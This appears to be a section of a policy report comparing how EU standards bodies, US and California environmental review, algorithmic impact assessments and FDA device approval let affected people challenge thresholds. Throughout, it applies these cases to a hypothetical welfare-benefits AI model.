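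She closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the bodies' procedures more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

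Both sides can find support in the decision, because the Ombudsman rejected the charge that the Commission failed in its duties but accepted that the procedures should be more open. The decision does not settle whether any AI standard protects people well enough, since she was examining the Commission's conduct. She also cannot compel CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, to publish anything.

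### Objecting to a standard already in force

A claimant who first hears of a standard after the Commission has cited it cannot object directly. Under the EU's standardisation regulation, only a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, on the ground that the standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission, which has already approved the standard, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

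There is a case for limiting who may object. Developers invest in following a cited standard, and they could not rely on it if any competitor or campaigner could reopen it. Governments and members of parliament also answer to voters, unlike a self-appointed group. But the claimants first have to persuade one of them to take up the case, and the government they approach may run the agency that uses the model. A fairer rule might let a national equality body object as well, or require the Commission to answer any objection with new evidence of harm, without changing who can amend the standard.

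Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the present one. Until lawmakers adopt it, claimants have their best chance to object during the public enquiry, when they can comment through their national standards body and ask its AI committee to vote against the draft.

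## Answering objections in environmental review

Environmental review deals with one project at a time, such as a mine or a railway, whereas standards committees write rules for a whole industry. Review is therefore closer to the decision to launch a particular model. A public body that wants to build or license the project has to study the likely harm and hear objections before it decides, but it can still decide against the objectors.

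### From draft to decision

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, covers projects that a federal agency builds, funds or permits. If a project may do significant harm, the agency must write an environmental impact statement. From 1978 until 2025, regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, set out the steps:

1. The agency announced the study and asked the public what it should cover.
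2. It published a draft statement comparing the project with alternatives, including doing nothing.
3. Anyone could comment on the draft for at least 45 days.
4. The agency published a final statement with its replies. It had to answer each substantive point by changing the options, correcting or extending the analysis, or explaining why the point called for no change.
5. It issued a record of decision, which named the option least harmful to the environment and gave the reasons for the agency's choice.
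6. Opponents could sue. The court asked whether the agency had considered the evidence and explained itself, and did not substitute its own choice.

Under these rules, the claimants in the benefits example could have commented that the agency's draft counted wrong flags but ignored late payments. The agency would then have had to measure late payments or explain publicly why it would not.

### A duty to explain, with no ban on harm

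In the 1980s the Forest Service studied a plan for a ski resort in Washington State's Methow Valley, where a large herd of mule deer wintered. The Service expected the resort to shrink the herd by about 15%, while the state's game department feared a loss of 50%. A federal appeals court held that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required the Service to reduce the harm. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The justices wrote that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise" decisions, and that the Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer. As the Environmental Law Reporter (1989) explained, agencies have to discuss ways of reducing harm but do not have to adopt them.

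NEPA therefore sets no acceptance threshold. An agency that discloses severe environmental harm and explains its choice has complied. The duty to disclose still has some force, because officials may drop a plan they would be embarrassed to defend in print, and opponents can use the published figures elsewhere. The ski resort was never built, although the Court had allowed it to go ahead.

### What duty to answer remains

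The Council on Environmental Quality had issued its National Environmental Policy Act regulations under a presidential order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The council concluded that it had no power to keep the regulations, and they lapsed that April. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final. Each federal agency now follows its own procedures.

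The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) moved most of the department's NEPA rules into an internal handbook, which it can change more quickly. The handbook requires public comment at only one point, when the department announces that it will write an impact statement. Publishing a draft is optional. The department argues that Congress required only this when it amended NEPA in 2023, and that requiring comment on every draft could conflict with the two-year deadline in the same amendments. It adds that its bureaus still voluntarily invite comments on many drafts, and lists recent examples involving logging, roads and a campground.

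Early comment lets both sides argue about the definition of harm and the measure before either has seen results it might want to protect. But people who can comment only before the study begins can't point out mistakes in it. The claimants could ask the agency to count late payments, for example, but they might not learn until after the decision that it had measured the delays from the wrong day.

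Under the Department of Agriculture's rules, officials must consider comments that raise substantive issues and "should address" them in writing, but "need not address every comment individually", according to Mondaq's *US Department of Agriculture Finalizes Updated NEPA Procedures*. NEPA itself requires the views of federal, state and local agencies to accompany a proposal through review, but its text does not mention replies to members of the public. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objected to the department's rules, arguing that NEPA does require agencies to respond to the public. Federal law separately forbids arbitrary agency decisions, so an agency that ignores strong evidence still risks losing in court.

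That risk shrank in May 2025. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeal court rejected the statement because it included too little about the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, holding that courts owe agencies substantial deference in these cases and that the board did not have to study separate projects at either end of the line, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard or created a new one. Even when an agency's study breaks the law, the court does not always have to suspend the project while the agency fixes the study, according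 to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

The benefits agency faces a similar question about scope. It could argue that the model only flags applications and that investigators cause the delays. Given the deference the Court now requires, a judge would probably accept a reasonable explanation for leaving delays out. That may be sensible for a railway board with no power over oil wells, but the benefits agency employs the investigators and so has some control over delays.

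Environmental review may change further. On 1 December 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act and sent it to the president (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026). Supporters say long reviews delay power lines, mines and other projects. Critics warn that the bill's shorter timelines and narrower access to the courts could reduce scrutiny of environmental harm (Jones, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, 2026).

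### California's fair-argument rule

The California Environmental Quality Act covers projects that state and local bodies carry out or approve. Its process is closer to a dispute over a pass-fail criterion, because the state encourages these bodies to publish "thresholds of significance". An effect within the threshold normally counts as insignificant, just as a benefits model within the developer's 2% limit passes.

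Residents can challenge a result even if it meets the threshold. An agency must prepare a full environmental impact report whenever substantial evidence supports a "fair argument" that a project may do significant harm. As Abbott & Kindermann's *Georgetown Preservation Society v. County of El Dorado* (2019) explains, the standard of proof is deliberately low. Residents do not have to show that harm is likely, or that their evidence is better than the agency's.

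Robie (2004) explained for a state appeal court in *Protect the Historic Amador Waterways v. Amador Water Agency* why a threshold cannot settle the matter. A water agency wanted to replace a leaky 130-year-old canal with a pipeline. The leaks fed local streams, and the agency's study predicted that one creek would run dry in late summer in all but the wettest years, but its report called the change insignificant. The agency had taken its thresholds from a state checklist, and the residents complained that none covered a loss of water from streams.

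The claimants have the same complaint about a criterion that ignores late payments. Robie held that an agency must consider every fair argument about significant harm, whether or not the project meets a threshold. The residents won on a narrower point, which was that the report gave no reason for its conclusion about the streams. The court therefore could not tell whether the agency had weighed the evidence or only gone through its checklist. The agency had to correct that part of the report, but it did not have to start again or abandon the pipeline.

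The court also applied a low standard for what counts as a reason. The residents had challenged a single sentence saying that streamside plants would "continue to thrive" without the leaks, and the court accepted it as an adequate statement of reasons. The residents did not argue that the evidence failed to support the sentence, though they could have.

In the Amador case the agency had already prepared a full report, but in a later case residents used the rule to obtain one. Fremont had approved a housing and shopping development in the historic district of Niles without a full report. A professional traffic study had found effects below the city's thresholds, but the California Court of Appeal (2018) held that there was substantial evidence for a fair argument of significant traffic effects. That evidence included residents' own observations of the road.

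Personal testimony does not always succeed. In a 2021 case about replacing a bridge in El Dorado County, residents said the work could trap them in a wildfire. The court found their general statements insufficient, according to RWG Law's *General Public Testimony About Impacts Insufficient to Meet “Fair Argument” CEQA Test* (2021). Robie wrote that opinion too, and CEQA Developments' *Flunking CEQA’s Fair Argument Test* (2021) reports that he also faulted the residents for arguing that the project might endanger them, when the test was whether it might have a significant effect on the environment.

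A developer could adopt a version of this rule. Suppose the benefits model flags 1.1% of blameless applicants and passes, but a claimants' group produces dated letters and bank statements from 30 people whose payments stopped while their papers were in order. This evidence would justify a test of late payments at the developer's expense, but not failing the model, because it does not show how common the problem is. A general statement that the system is cruel would not justify a test. The rule spares claimants from having to prove their case when they have the least data, but does not give them the final decision.

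California's law does not give residents the final decision either. After a full report, an agency must adopt feasible measures to reduce significant harm, which is more than NEPA requires. The agency can then approve a project that would still do significant harm if it states in writing why the benefits outweigh the harm.

The low bar also lets people delay projects for other reasons. Neighbours who do not want new housing can raise a fair argument about traffic, and the people who would have lived there are rarely at the hearing. In June 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 130 and SB 131, that exempt many projects from review. AB 130 covers most housing on sites of up to 20 acres in built-up areas, if it meets local planning rules and avoids sensitive land. SB 131 covers other projects, including day-care centres, food banks, rural health clinics and advanced factories on industrial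 land. If a housing project fails to qualify for an exemption because of a single condition, SB 131 limits the review to the effects of that condition.

Legislators dropped a proposal from the same year to weaken the fair-argument rule itself, so it still applies to projects outside the exemptions. Exempting a whole category saves the most time when the category is harmless, but it can block a well-founded objection, which is why some environmental groups opposed the exemption for factories. A company could exempt its spelling checkers from such a rule and keep it for models that can cut off someone's income.

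### Choosing the experts together

In comment and response, the agency commissions the study and opponents look for faults in it. Each side may then hire its own expert, and the decision-maker has to choose between them. In joint fact-finding, the two sides choose the experts together and agree on the questions and methods before the work starts.

Sugar workers in Chichigalpa, Nicaragua, and their employer used this approach in a dispute over kidney disease. Many cane workers there had died young of it. An association of former workers and widows blamed working conditions at Nicaragua Sugar Estates, and the company denied that the work was the cause. In 2008 the association complained to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the World Bank Group's loans to private companies. Its mediators brought together the association and the company, which jointly chose a research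 team from Boston University.

In *Changes in Kidney Function among Nicaraguan Sugarcane Workers*, Laws, Brooks and colleagues (2015) tested 284 workers in seven jobs before and near the end of a harvest. Kidney function fell more among cane cutters, seed cutters and irrigators than among factory workers, which pointed to heavy work in the heat as a possible cause. But the team also found early signs of kidney damage in teenagers from the region, which suggested that some of the harm begins before people start work. The findings did not establish a single cause or fully support either side.

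Even so, the company and the association stayed in talks and agreed on food aid and other support for sick workers without first settling who was to blame. The process had weaknesses, since sugar producers helped pay for the later studies and the harvest results came years after the complaint. A model's developer may not be willing to wait that long, but recounting existing test cases takes far less time than a medical study.

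The method suits disagreements about facts and measurement. In Amsterdam, the city and the Participation Council could have chosen a statistician together and agreed on how to count wrongful investigations in the pilot. This agreement might have prevented the later argument over whether the model performed better than caseworkers, but it would not have answered the council's objection to scoring everyone.

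### Whether comments change decisions

Stava and colleagues (2025) found that public comments had led to substantive changes in about three-fifths of the federal impact statements they examined. This suggests that commenting is often worthwhile, but it does not show how much harm the changes prevented, since a rerouted footpath and a cancelled mine both count as changes. The finding also depends on agencies' own accounts of why they changed their plans.

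Two agencies responded very differently to comments on their rule-making during the recent repeal of the NEPA regulations. The Council on Environmental Quality received about 108,385 submissions on its plan to remove the central regulations, of which about 90,000 were form letters and about 457 were unique comments. The council changed nothing, because it believed it had no legal power to keep the regulations and no comment persuaded it otherwise. The Department of the Interior received more than 6,600 comments on its own new procedures. It made some changes, including restoring binding rules on how state, local and tribal agencies take part in reviews, but refused to restore the requirement to seek comment on drafts.

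The number of letters mattered less than whether the decision-maker thought it could act on them. The council could have saved people effort by saying at the start that only a legal argument about its powers could change the result. The changes at Interior mainly benefited other public bodies, which already had a formal role. Members of the public did not regain the right many of them had asked for.

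### Cost and delay

Impact statements are slow. The Department of the Interior cites figures from the council showing how long agencies took to complete them:

| Years | Statements completed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | 621 | 3.5 years |
| 2017 to 2020 | 436 | 3.1 years |
| 2021 to 2024 | 232 | 2.4 years |

Some commenters argued from these figures that agencies were already speeding up without the new procedures. The department replied that agencies may have become faster only because they had fewer statements to write, and that they had also received extra money for reviews. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right. Either way, the latest median is still above the two-year legal limit.

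Public comment takes up little of this time. The old minimum of 45 days is about 5% of 2.4 years, though reading and answering the comments takes longer. Fear of lawsuits adds more time, because agencies try to cover every point that an opponent might raise in court. The House Natural Resources Committee (2025), in a memo arguing for reform, says that statements average over 600 pages and that lawsuits over them take an average of 4.2 years to resolve. It counts about 39 appeals a year between 2013 and 2022. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that also favours faster permitting, found that agencies won about 80% of such appeals. Most of these suits therefore delayed projects without showing that the agency had broken the law, although the threat of a suit may have made the agencies' studies good enough to win.

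Few agencies track what they spend on environmental review. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, reported in 2014 that the Department of Energy paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per impact statement. Under 1% of federal projects get an impact statement, because most projects fall into categories that agencies have already judged harmless. A developer that answered written objections without giving objectors a right to sue would avoid much of the cost, but it would not face the legal pressure that makes agencies take objections seriously.

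### Algorithmic impact assessments

Several researchers have proposed a similar procedure for AI. Selbst (2017), in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, wanted police forces to publish "algorithmic impact statements" modelled on NEPA before adopting predictive software. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in the AI Now Institute report *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, extended the idea to all public agencies. Under their plan, an agency would disclose each system, assess its likely effects, take public comments and give outside researchers access. People could then challenge an agency that failed to address their concerns.

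Canada has required federal departments to carry out such assessments since 2020. A department fills in a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system in one of four impact levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such as outside review and more human involvement. The department must publish the results, but it answers the questions itself and does not have to hold a public comment period first.

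Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) criticised this kind of self-assessment in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. They distinguish harms, which people experience, from impacts, which are the measurable stand-ins used in an assessment. If developers alone choose the stand-ins, they are likely to pick what they can easily measure and fix, and the assessment may show no problem while people are still being harmed. The water agency's checklist in Amador had this fault, since its questions about water did not cover a creek running dry. Metcalf and colleagues therefore want affected people to help define the impacts.

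Developers can fairly reply that outsiders without access to the system could only guess at its error rates. This justifies letting developers run the tests, but not letting them alone choose what the tests measure. Similarly, American environmental law allows a company that wants a permit to write its own impact statement, but a federal agency must evaluate the statement independently and take responsibility for it.

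The United States has no general law requiring impact assessments for AI. Members have introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act several times since 2019, but Congress has not passed it. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to assess their own "high-impact" AI systems before using them and to seek public feedback where appropriate. The instruction did not apply to private companies or state welfare agencies.

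Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The requirement is due to start in December 2027, along with the other rules for sensitive uses. A welfare agency, for example, will have to describe how it will use the model, for how long and how often, and which groups it is likely to affect. It must also describe the specific risks to those groups, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

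The agency must then send the results to the national regulator. Article 27 does not require it to publish a draft, invite comments or answer objections, the steps that gave American objectors a reply. The Act's preamble says only that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups "where appropriate". Like NEPA, the article sets no limit on harm. It also allows a deployer, in similar cases, to rely on an assessment the developer has carried out. If that assessment counts wrong flags but not late payments, the agency's own may have the same gap unless someone at the agency, or a claimant it chooses to consult, notices it.

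## Weighing patients' thresholds in medical device approval

Environmental review requires an agency to explain its decision but sets no limit on the harm the agency may approve. A medical device regulator has to decide whether a product passes, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes considers patients' own thresholds when making that decision. It uses surveys that measure which risks patients would accept for which benefits, and calls the results patient preference information.

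### How the FDA weighs benefit against risk

The maker of a high-risk device, such as an implant, must give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. Under the legal tests explained in FDA's *Patient Preference Information* (2016), a device is safe enough if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, and effective enough if it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of its intended patients. Neither test contains a number. Makers set numerical targets for their clinical trials, but the FDA can still approve a device that misses one.

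Somebody therefore has to judge whether a modest weight loss, for example, is worth an operation, and patients may disagree with surgeons and with one another. If many well-informed patients would accept a device's risks for its benefits, that can support approval. The FDA can also approve a device for only some patients. In the guidance's hypothetical example, a knee implant has disappointing results in the trial as a whole but helps people in the worst pain by more than the minimum they say they would accept, so the agency may approve it for them alone.

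### How choices become a number

Most people cannot say what risk of complications they would accept. In a discrete-choice experiment, they only have to choose between two treatments. Here is an invented pair:

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight lost | 10% | 5% |
| Risk of a serious complication | 3% | 1% |

Each person answers several such questions with different figures. The analyst assumes that people give each device a score, which rises with weight loss and falls with risk, and that they usually choose the higher score:

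chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A computer then finds the weights that best reproduce everyone's answers. Suppose each percentage point of weight loss adds 0.10 to a device's score and each percentage point of risk subtracts 0.40. Device A then scores −0.2 and device B scores 0.1, so about 43% of people should choose A. The greatest risk people would accept to lose 10% of their weight is the one that cancels out the benefit, which is 10 × 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 2.5 percentage points.

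The same method can measure how many of one kind of error patients would accept from an AI model to avoid one of another kind. If the pairs describe cancer detectors, and each extra missed tumour lowers the score by 0.06 while each extra false alarm lowers it by 0.005, patients would accept 12 false alarms to avoid one missed tumour.

The estimated thresholds are less precise than the arithmetic suggests. *A discrete choice experiment to explore patients’ willingness to risk disease relapse* asked about stopping treatment for psoriatic arthritis, a joint disease. Each extra percentage point of relapse risk lowered an option's score by 0.0245, and going from some nausea to none raised it by 0.7997, so patients would accept 32.6 extra points of risk for that improvement. To go from severe nausea to some nausea, they would apparently accept 76.1 extra points, which would raise a 30% relapse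 risk to more than 100%. The study had measured the effect of relapse risk between 30% and 50% and then applied it far outside that range.

Averages can also mislead because some people refuse to trade risk for benefit. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* surveyed patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, about a treatment that uses modified immune cells. Patients who weighed risks against benefits would accept up to an 8% risk of dying from the treatment for two more years without a relapse, if it limited their daily lives only slightly and did not put them in hospital with severe side effects. The researchers did not calculate a figure for patients who mainly tried to minimize the risk of death.

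The wording of a risk can also affect patients' choices. The FDA cites an experiment in which more people chose lung cancer surgery when they heard that 90% of patients survive it than when they heard that 10% die. Its guidance recommends presenting risks both ways and testing whether people have understood them.

### The obesity survey

*Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2015) reports the first such survey designed to inform the FDA's decisions on devices. The survey covered 540 American adults with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, the usual definition of obesity. The agency paid for the work and drew the sample from an online panel that resembled the country's population.

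The imaginary devices differed in the amount and duration of weight loss, the improvement in related illnesses, the type of operation, the restrictions on diet, the side effects, and the risks of hospitalisation and death. The researchers used the answers to build a calculator that gives the smallest weight loss patients would accept for a given risk, or the greatest risk of death they would accept for a given weight loss. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to lose about 10% of their body weight for five years, while more cautious patients would want to lose more weight for the same risk.

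### The Maestro decision

The FDA soon had a difficult case on which to use the survey. EnteroMedics had developed the Maestro system, an implant that sends electrical pulses to the vagus nerve to reduce hunger. In its main trial, researchers randomly assigned 162 patients to the real device and 77 to a dummy that delivered no current to the nerve, though six of the 239 never received an implant. Everyone also received advice on diet and exercise. The trial measured "excess weight", meaning weight above a BMI of 25. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM* reproduces the FDA's summary, which gives these results after 12 months:

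| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share of excess weight lost, compared with the dummy | More than 10 points, with 95% confidence | 8.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 13.9) |
| Patients who lost at least 20% of their excess weight | At least 55% | 52.5% |
| Patients who lost at least 25% of their excess weight | At least 45% | 38.3% |
| Patients with serious adverse events from the device, operation or therapy | Less than 15% | 3.7% |

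Maestro met its safety target but missed all its effectiveness targets. Patients with the real device lost 24.4% of their excess weight and those with the dummy lost 15.9%, so the device clearly had some effect. The trial could not establish whether the true difference was more or less than 10 points, so the verdict on the first effectiveness target depended partly on EnteroMedics having to prove that it was more.

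In June 2014 an outside panel advising the FDA voted 8 to 1 that the device was safe, 5 to 4 that the company had not shown it to be effective, and 6 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. At least two members must therefore have thought the benefits outweighed the risks even though effectiveness had not been shown, which a single vote on approval would not have shown.

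The panel considered the 18-month results supportive, according to Nutrition Insight's *FDA approves first of kind device to treat obesity*. By then the gap between the groups had grown to 13.5 points. But after the first year, patients had started to learn which implant they had, because those with the dummy could switch to the real device. Only 72% of the device group and 55% of the dummy group were still in the follow-up. The company would have missed the original target even if it had used these results, because the confidence interval ran from 5.7 to 21.3 points.

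The FDA approved Maestro on 14 January 2015. It cited the trial, the panel's advice and the survey, which it took to show that some patients would accept the implant's risks for the weight loss they could expect. It also required the company to follow at least 100 patients for five years.

The survey gives the decision only partial support, because the trial was too small and too short to show whether Maestro offered a tradeoff that patients would accept. Excess weight made up about 39% of the patients' total weight, so those with the device lost about 9.5% of their body weight and those with the dummy about 6%. The 9.5% loss is close to the 10% that risk-tolerant patients wanted in return for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. However, only about 3 percentage points of it came from the device's pulses, and nobody had yet shown that the loss would last five years. No patient died, but only 157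 received the real device, which is too few to rule out a death rate of 1 in 100.

When a regulator approves a device that missed its targets, people may also suspect that it moved the threshold to fit the result. The regulator can avoid this by surveying patients before the trial and basing the trial's target on their answers. Ho and colleagues reported that the FDA was already using their calculator to define the minimum effectiveness of new weight-loss devices.

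### Preference evidence since Maestro

The agency has since allowed for such surveys at every stage, from early design to monitoring after sale. FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026) announced the current guidance on 30 March 2026, replacing the 2016 version. Companies do not have to submit preference evidence, and the guidance binds neither them nor the agency. In the training talk *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle*, FDA economist Gebben explains that the new version keeps the old definition and adds more examples and an appendix on methods. The guidance recommends that people who answer a survey on their own take a tutorial and a quiz first, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices* (2026). The 2016 version also recommended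 this.

Preference evidence has played a part in few approvals. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* counted five completed marketing decisions that had used it by 2020, and attributed the low number partly to uncertainty about how to design an adequate study. In one case, a company's survey found that some patients would accept the risks of using a dialysis machine alone at home, and the FDA widened the machine's approved use. FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* describes this case and another, in which the agency heard patients' and parents' concerns about children's insulin pumps and then worked with a company to add a lock that prevents unintended doses.

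### Pulse oximeters and a stricter test

Affected people may want a stricter standard than the regulator's. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines light through it to estimate blood oxygen. Skin pigment can affect the reading, and a falsely high reading can hide a dangerous shortage of oxygen.

The FDA's 2013 guidance asked makers to test an oximeter on at least 10 healthy volunteers. At least two of them, or 15% if that was more, had to have dark skin. The usual measure of accuracy was the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error across readings. For most finger clips, it could be no higher than 3 percentage points.

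A device could pass this test while failing everyone with dark skin. In an invented example, a device has an error of 2 points on eight light-skinned volunteers and 5 points on two dark-skinned ones. With equal numbers of readings from each person, the overall error is √[(8 × 2² + 2 × 5²) ÷ 10], or about 2.9 points, so the device passes.

Researchers had reported less accurate oximeter readings in Black patients since at least 1990. In December 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings and blood tests taken within minutes of each other. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of the comparisons for Black patients and 3.6% of those for White patients. Researchers at Johns Hopkins later linked such errors to delays in recognising that Black and Hispanic patients with Covid qualified for treatment.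 Both groups worked from hospital records, which listed patients' race but not their skin tone. The records show a gap in accuracy that the FDA's test could easily miss, but they alone cannot prove how many patients the errors harmed.

On 7 January 2025 the FDA proposed a stricter test in its draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The draft recommended at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter from each of the light, medium and dark parts of the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone Scale. Testers would also measure pigment with an instrument, since people can disagree about shades. A separate criterion would limit the difference in average error between skin tones to 1.5 points at higher oxygen levels and 3.5 points at lower ones. Al-Faruque reported in *Pulse Oximeters* (2025) that the agency also wants labels to state a device's limitations clearly.

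The hypothetical clip would narrowly fail on the new mix of people even under the old 3-point limit. If a quarter of its readings had an error of 5 points and the rest 2 points, its overall error would be 3.04. The limit on differences between groups matters more, because a maker cannot offset a large error in one group with better readings in another.

Comments on the FDA's draft closed on 10 March 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Almost 21 months later, the FDA still lists it as a draft, "Not for implementation". Larger studies cost more, and makers may fairly ask for time to run them, but hospitals meanwhile continue to use devices that passed the old test.

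Resolving this dispute doesn't require a choice experiment. Patients with dark skin want readings as accurate as everyone else's, not an unusual balance of risk and benefit, and a larger test can show whether they get that accuracy. They also resemble the benefit claimants more closely than Maestro's patients do, because the hospital chooses the oximeter.

### Keeping dissent on file

FDA staff also disagree about thresholds, and two federal regulations govern how the agency handles these disagreements. Under one of them, 21 CFR 10.70, the file on each significant decision must contain the reasons for the decision and the recommendations of individual employees, including significant differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. Any employee who worked on the matter may add a signed and dated memo. Nobody may alter or remove a completed document, so later corrections go in a new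 one.

Under 21 CFR 10.75, FDA employees and interested people outside the agency can ask a supervisor to review a decision. The supervisor normally works from the existing file, and new information goes back to the staff who made the original decision. Device makers can also request outside scientific advice from the FDA's Medical Devices Dispute Resolution Panel. The panel can only advise, and patients who want a stricter test have no equivalent right to request its advice.

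The best-documented internal dispute concerned a drug, eteplirsen, which comes under different approval rules from devices. Sarepta Therapeutics developed it for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which boys lose their muscles because they make almost no dystrophin, a protein muscles need. The law allowed "accelerated" approval if the drug's effect on dystrophin was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. In April 2016 an advisory committee voted 7 to 6 that Sarepta had not shown this.

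The agency then asked for more data. It told Sarepta that it could approve the drug within four business days of receiving the data if they showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys 51 Clinical Development Timeline* (2016). The results, which arrived on 27 June, showed that average dystrophin in 12 boys had risen from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level.

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided on 14 July to approve the drug. Ellis Unger, who ran the office reviewing it, formally opposed the decision two days later and filed a 27-page appeal on 18 July (Unger, 2016, in *Agency Scientific Dispute*). Neither disputed that dystrophin had increased. BioCentury's *How much is enough?* (2016) reported that the commissioner, Robert Califf, reduced the conflict to whether the amount was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Woodcock rejected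 a minimum of 10% of the normal level, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*.

The appeal went first to a standing board, whose job, according to the board chair's memo published by the FDA, was to check whether the drug centre had fully considered the evidence. Califf then made the final decision on 16 September, deferring to Woodcock and saying that he had less technical expertise than those already involved and that the record contained adequate evidence for her conclusion. The FDA approved the drug three days later.

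Unger lost, but the agency published the memos, so anyone can check what each side accepted and where they disagreed. The documents also show that the FDA made an avoidable mistake by promising to act on a "meaningful" increase without saying how large that was. According to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*, Woodcock later criticised the review staff for never issuing clear guidance on how much would be enough. If the two sides had settled on a figure before the results arrived, they might still have disagreed, but neither could have suspected the other of choosing it to fit the data.

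### Who pays for the patients' voice

Patient groups often take money from the companies whose products they discuss. Matthew McCoy and colleagues reported in 2017 that at least 83% of 104 large American patient groups received industry funding. The National Health Council, which commented on the FDA's preference guidance on behalf of patients, has drug and device companies among its members. This funding makes a group's testimony a poor measure of how many patients agree with it. The group may still be right, since people with an untreatable disease may want new products regardless of who funds the group.

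A survey of randomly chosen patients reduces this problem but can have a similar one. Companies now sponsor more of the surveys that the FDA receives. A sponsor can leave an awkward risk out of the survey and, because submission is voluntary, withhold an unfavourable result. An AI developer could similarly omit a risk by asking claimants about wrong flags but not late payments. Before the survey starts, the two sides could agree on the questions and promise to publish the answers. Alternatively, an independent body could run the survey, as the FDA did for obesity devices.

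### Desperate patients and weak evidence

Critics of the eteplirsen decision feared that desperate families had pushed the agency into accepting a drug that might not work. According to BioPharma Dive, Unger complained that Woodcock had met with patient groups six to twelve times very early in the review. Pink Sheet's *FDA's Unger On Exondys Approval As Precedent* reports that he later described the "circus" atmosphere of the advisory meeting.

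Desperation can be a good reason to accept more risk, because someone with a fatal disease and no treatment has less to lose from a dangerous drug than a healthy person does. But respondents to a preference survey are told what the benefit is and asked what they would risk for it, so their answers cannot show whether the product delivers that benefit. The question about eteplirsen was whether 0.44% of normal dystrophin would help a child walk, and a family's willingness to take risks does not make that more likely.

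Preferences can still affect how much proof to demand. Woodcock argued for flexibility because Duchenne kills children, no treatment was available, few patients were eligible and the drug had been relatively safe. If rejecting a useful drug would do far more harm than approving a useless one, approving on weaker evidence is reasonable. Like the families, specialists at UCLA (2016) who had reviewed the published data were concerned about the delay, and they wrote to Woodcock to say so.

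Insurers and taxpayers, though, had to pay much of eteplirsen's price, which was about $300,000 a year for a typical patient when it went on sale. Woodcock also told the appeals board that the development of Duchenne drugs could suffer if the agency rejected this one, according to Pink Sheet's *Woodcock's Consideration of Sarepta Financial Issues Raises Eyebrows*. That risk is a reason to support research, but it isn't evidence that the drug works.

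### People who did not choose the product

Device approval differs from many AI disputes because patients can usually refuse. The FDA could approve Maestro for risk-tolerant patients without harming cautious ones, who could decline the operation. A welfare agency, however, has to choose one operating threshold for everybody. If half the applicants would accept a 4% risk of a wrong flag and the other half only 0.5%, a setting with a 2% risk exposes the second group to more risk than it would accept.

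Patients also get the benefit they take the risk for. In the choice experiment, the greatest acceptable risk is the value of the benefit divided by the harm patients assign to each percentage point of risk, so it is zero for a person who gains nothing. The Americans Dong and colleagues surveyed would accept an increase of about 2.4 percentage points in wrong rejections for each week saved in deciding claims. By that measure, saving two weeks could justify an increase of nearly 5 points, but saving only the agency's money could not justify any.

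Some claimants might accept a small risk to save public money, and a survey could measure how many. The questions would have to describe the gain honestly, including who receives it. If most claimants still said they would accept no risk, the agency could not call its error rate acceptable to them. It would need to argue that the benefit to others justifies imposing the risk, which a preference survey cannot establish.

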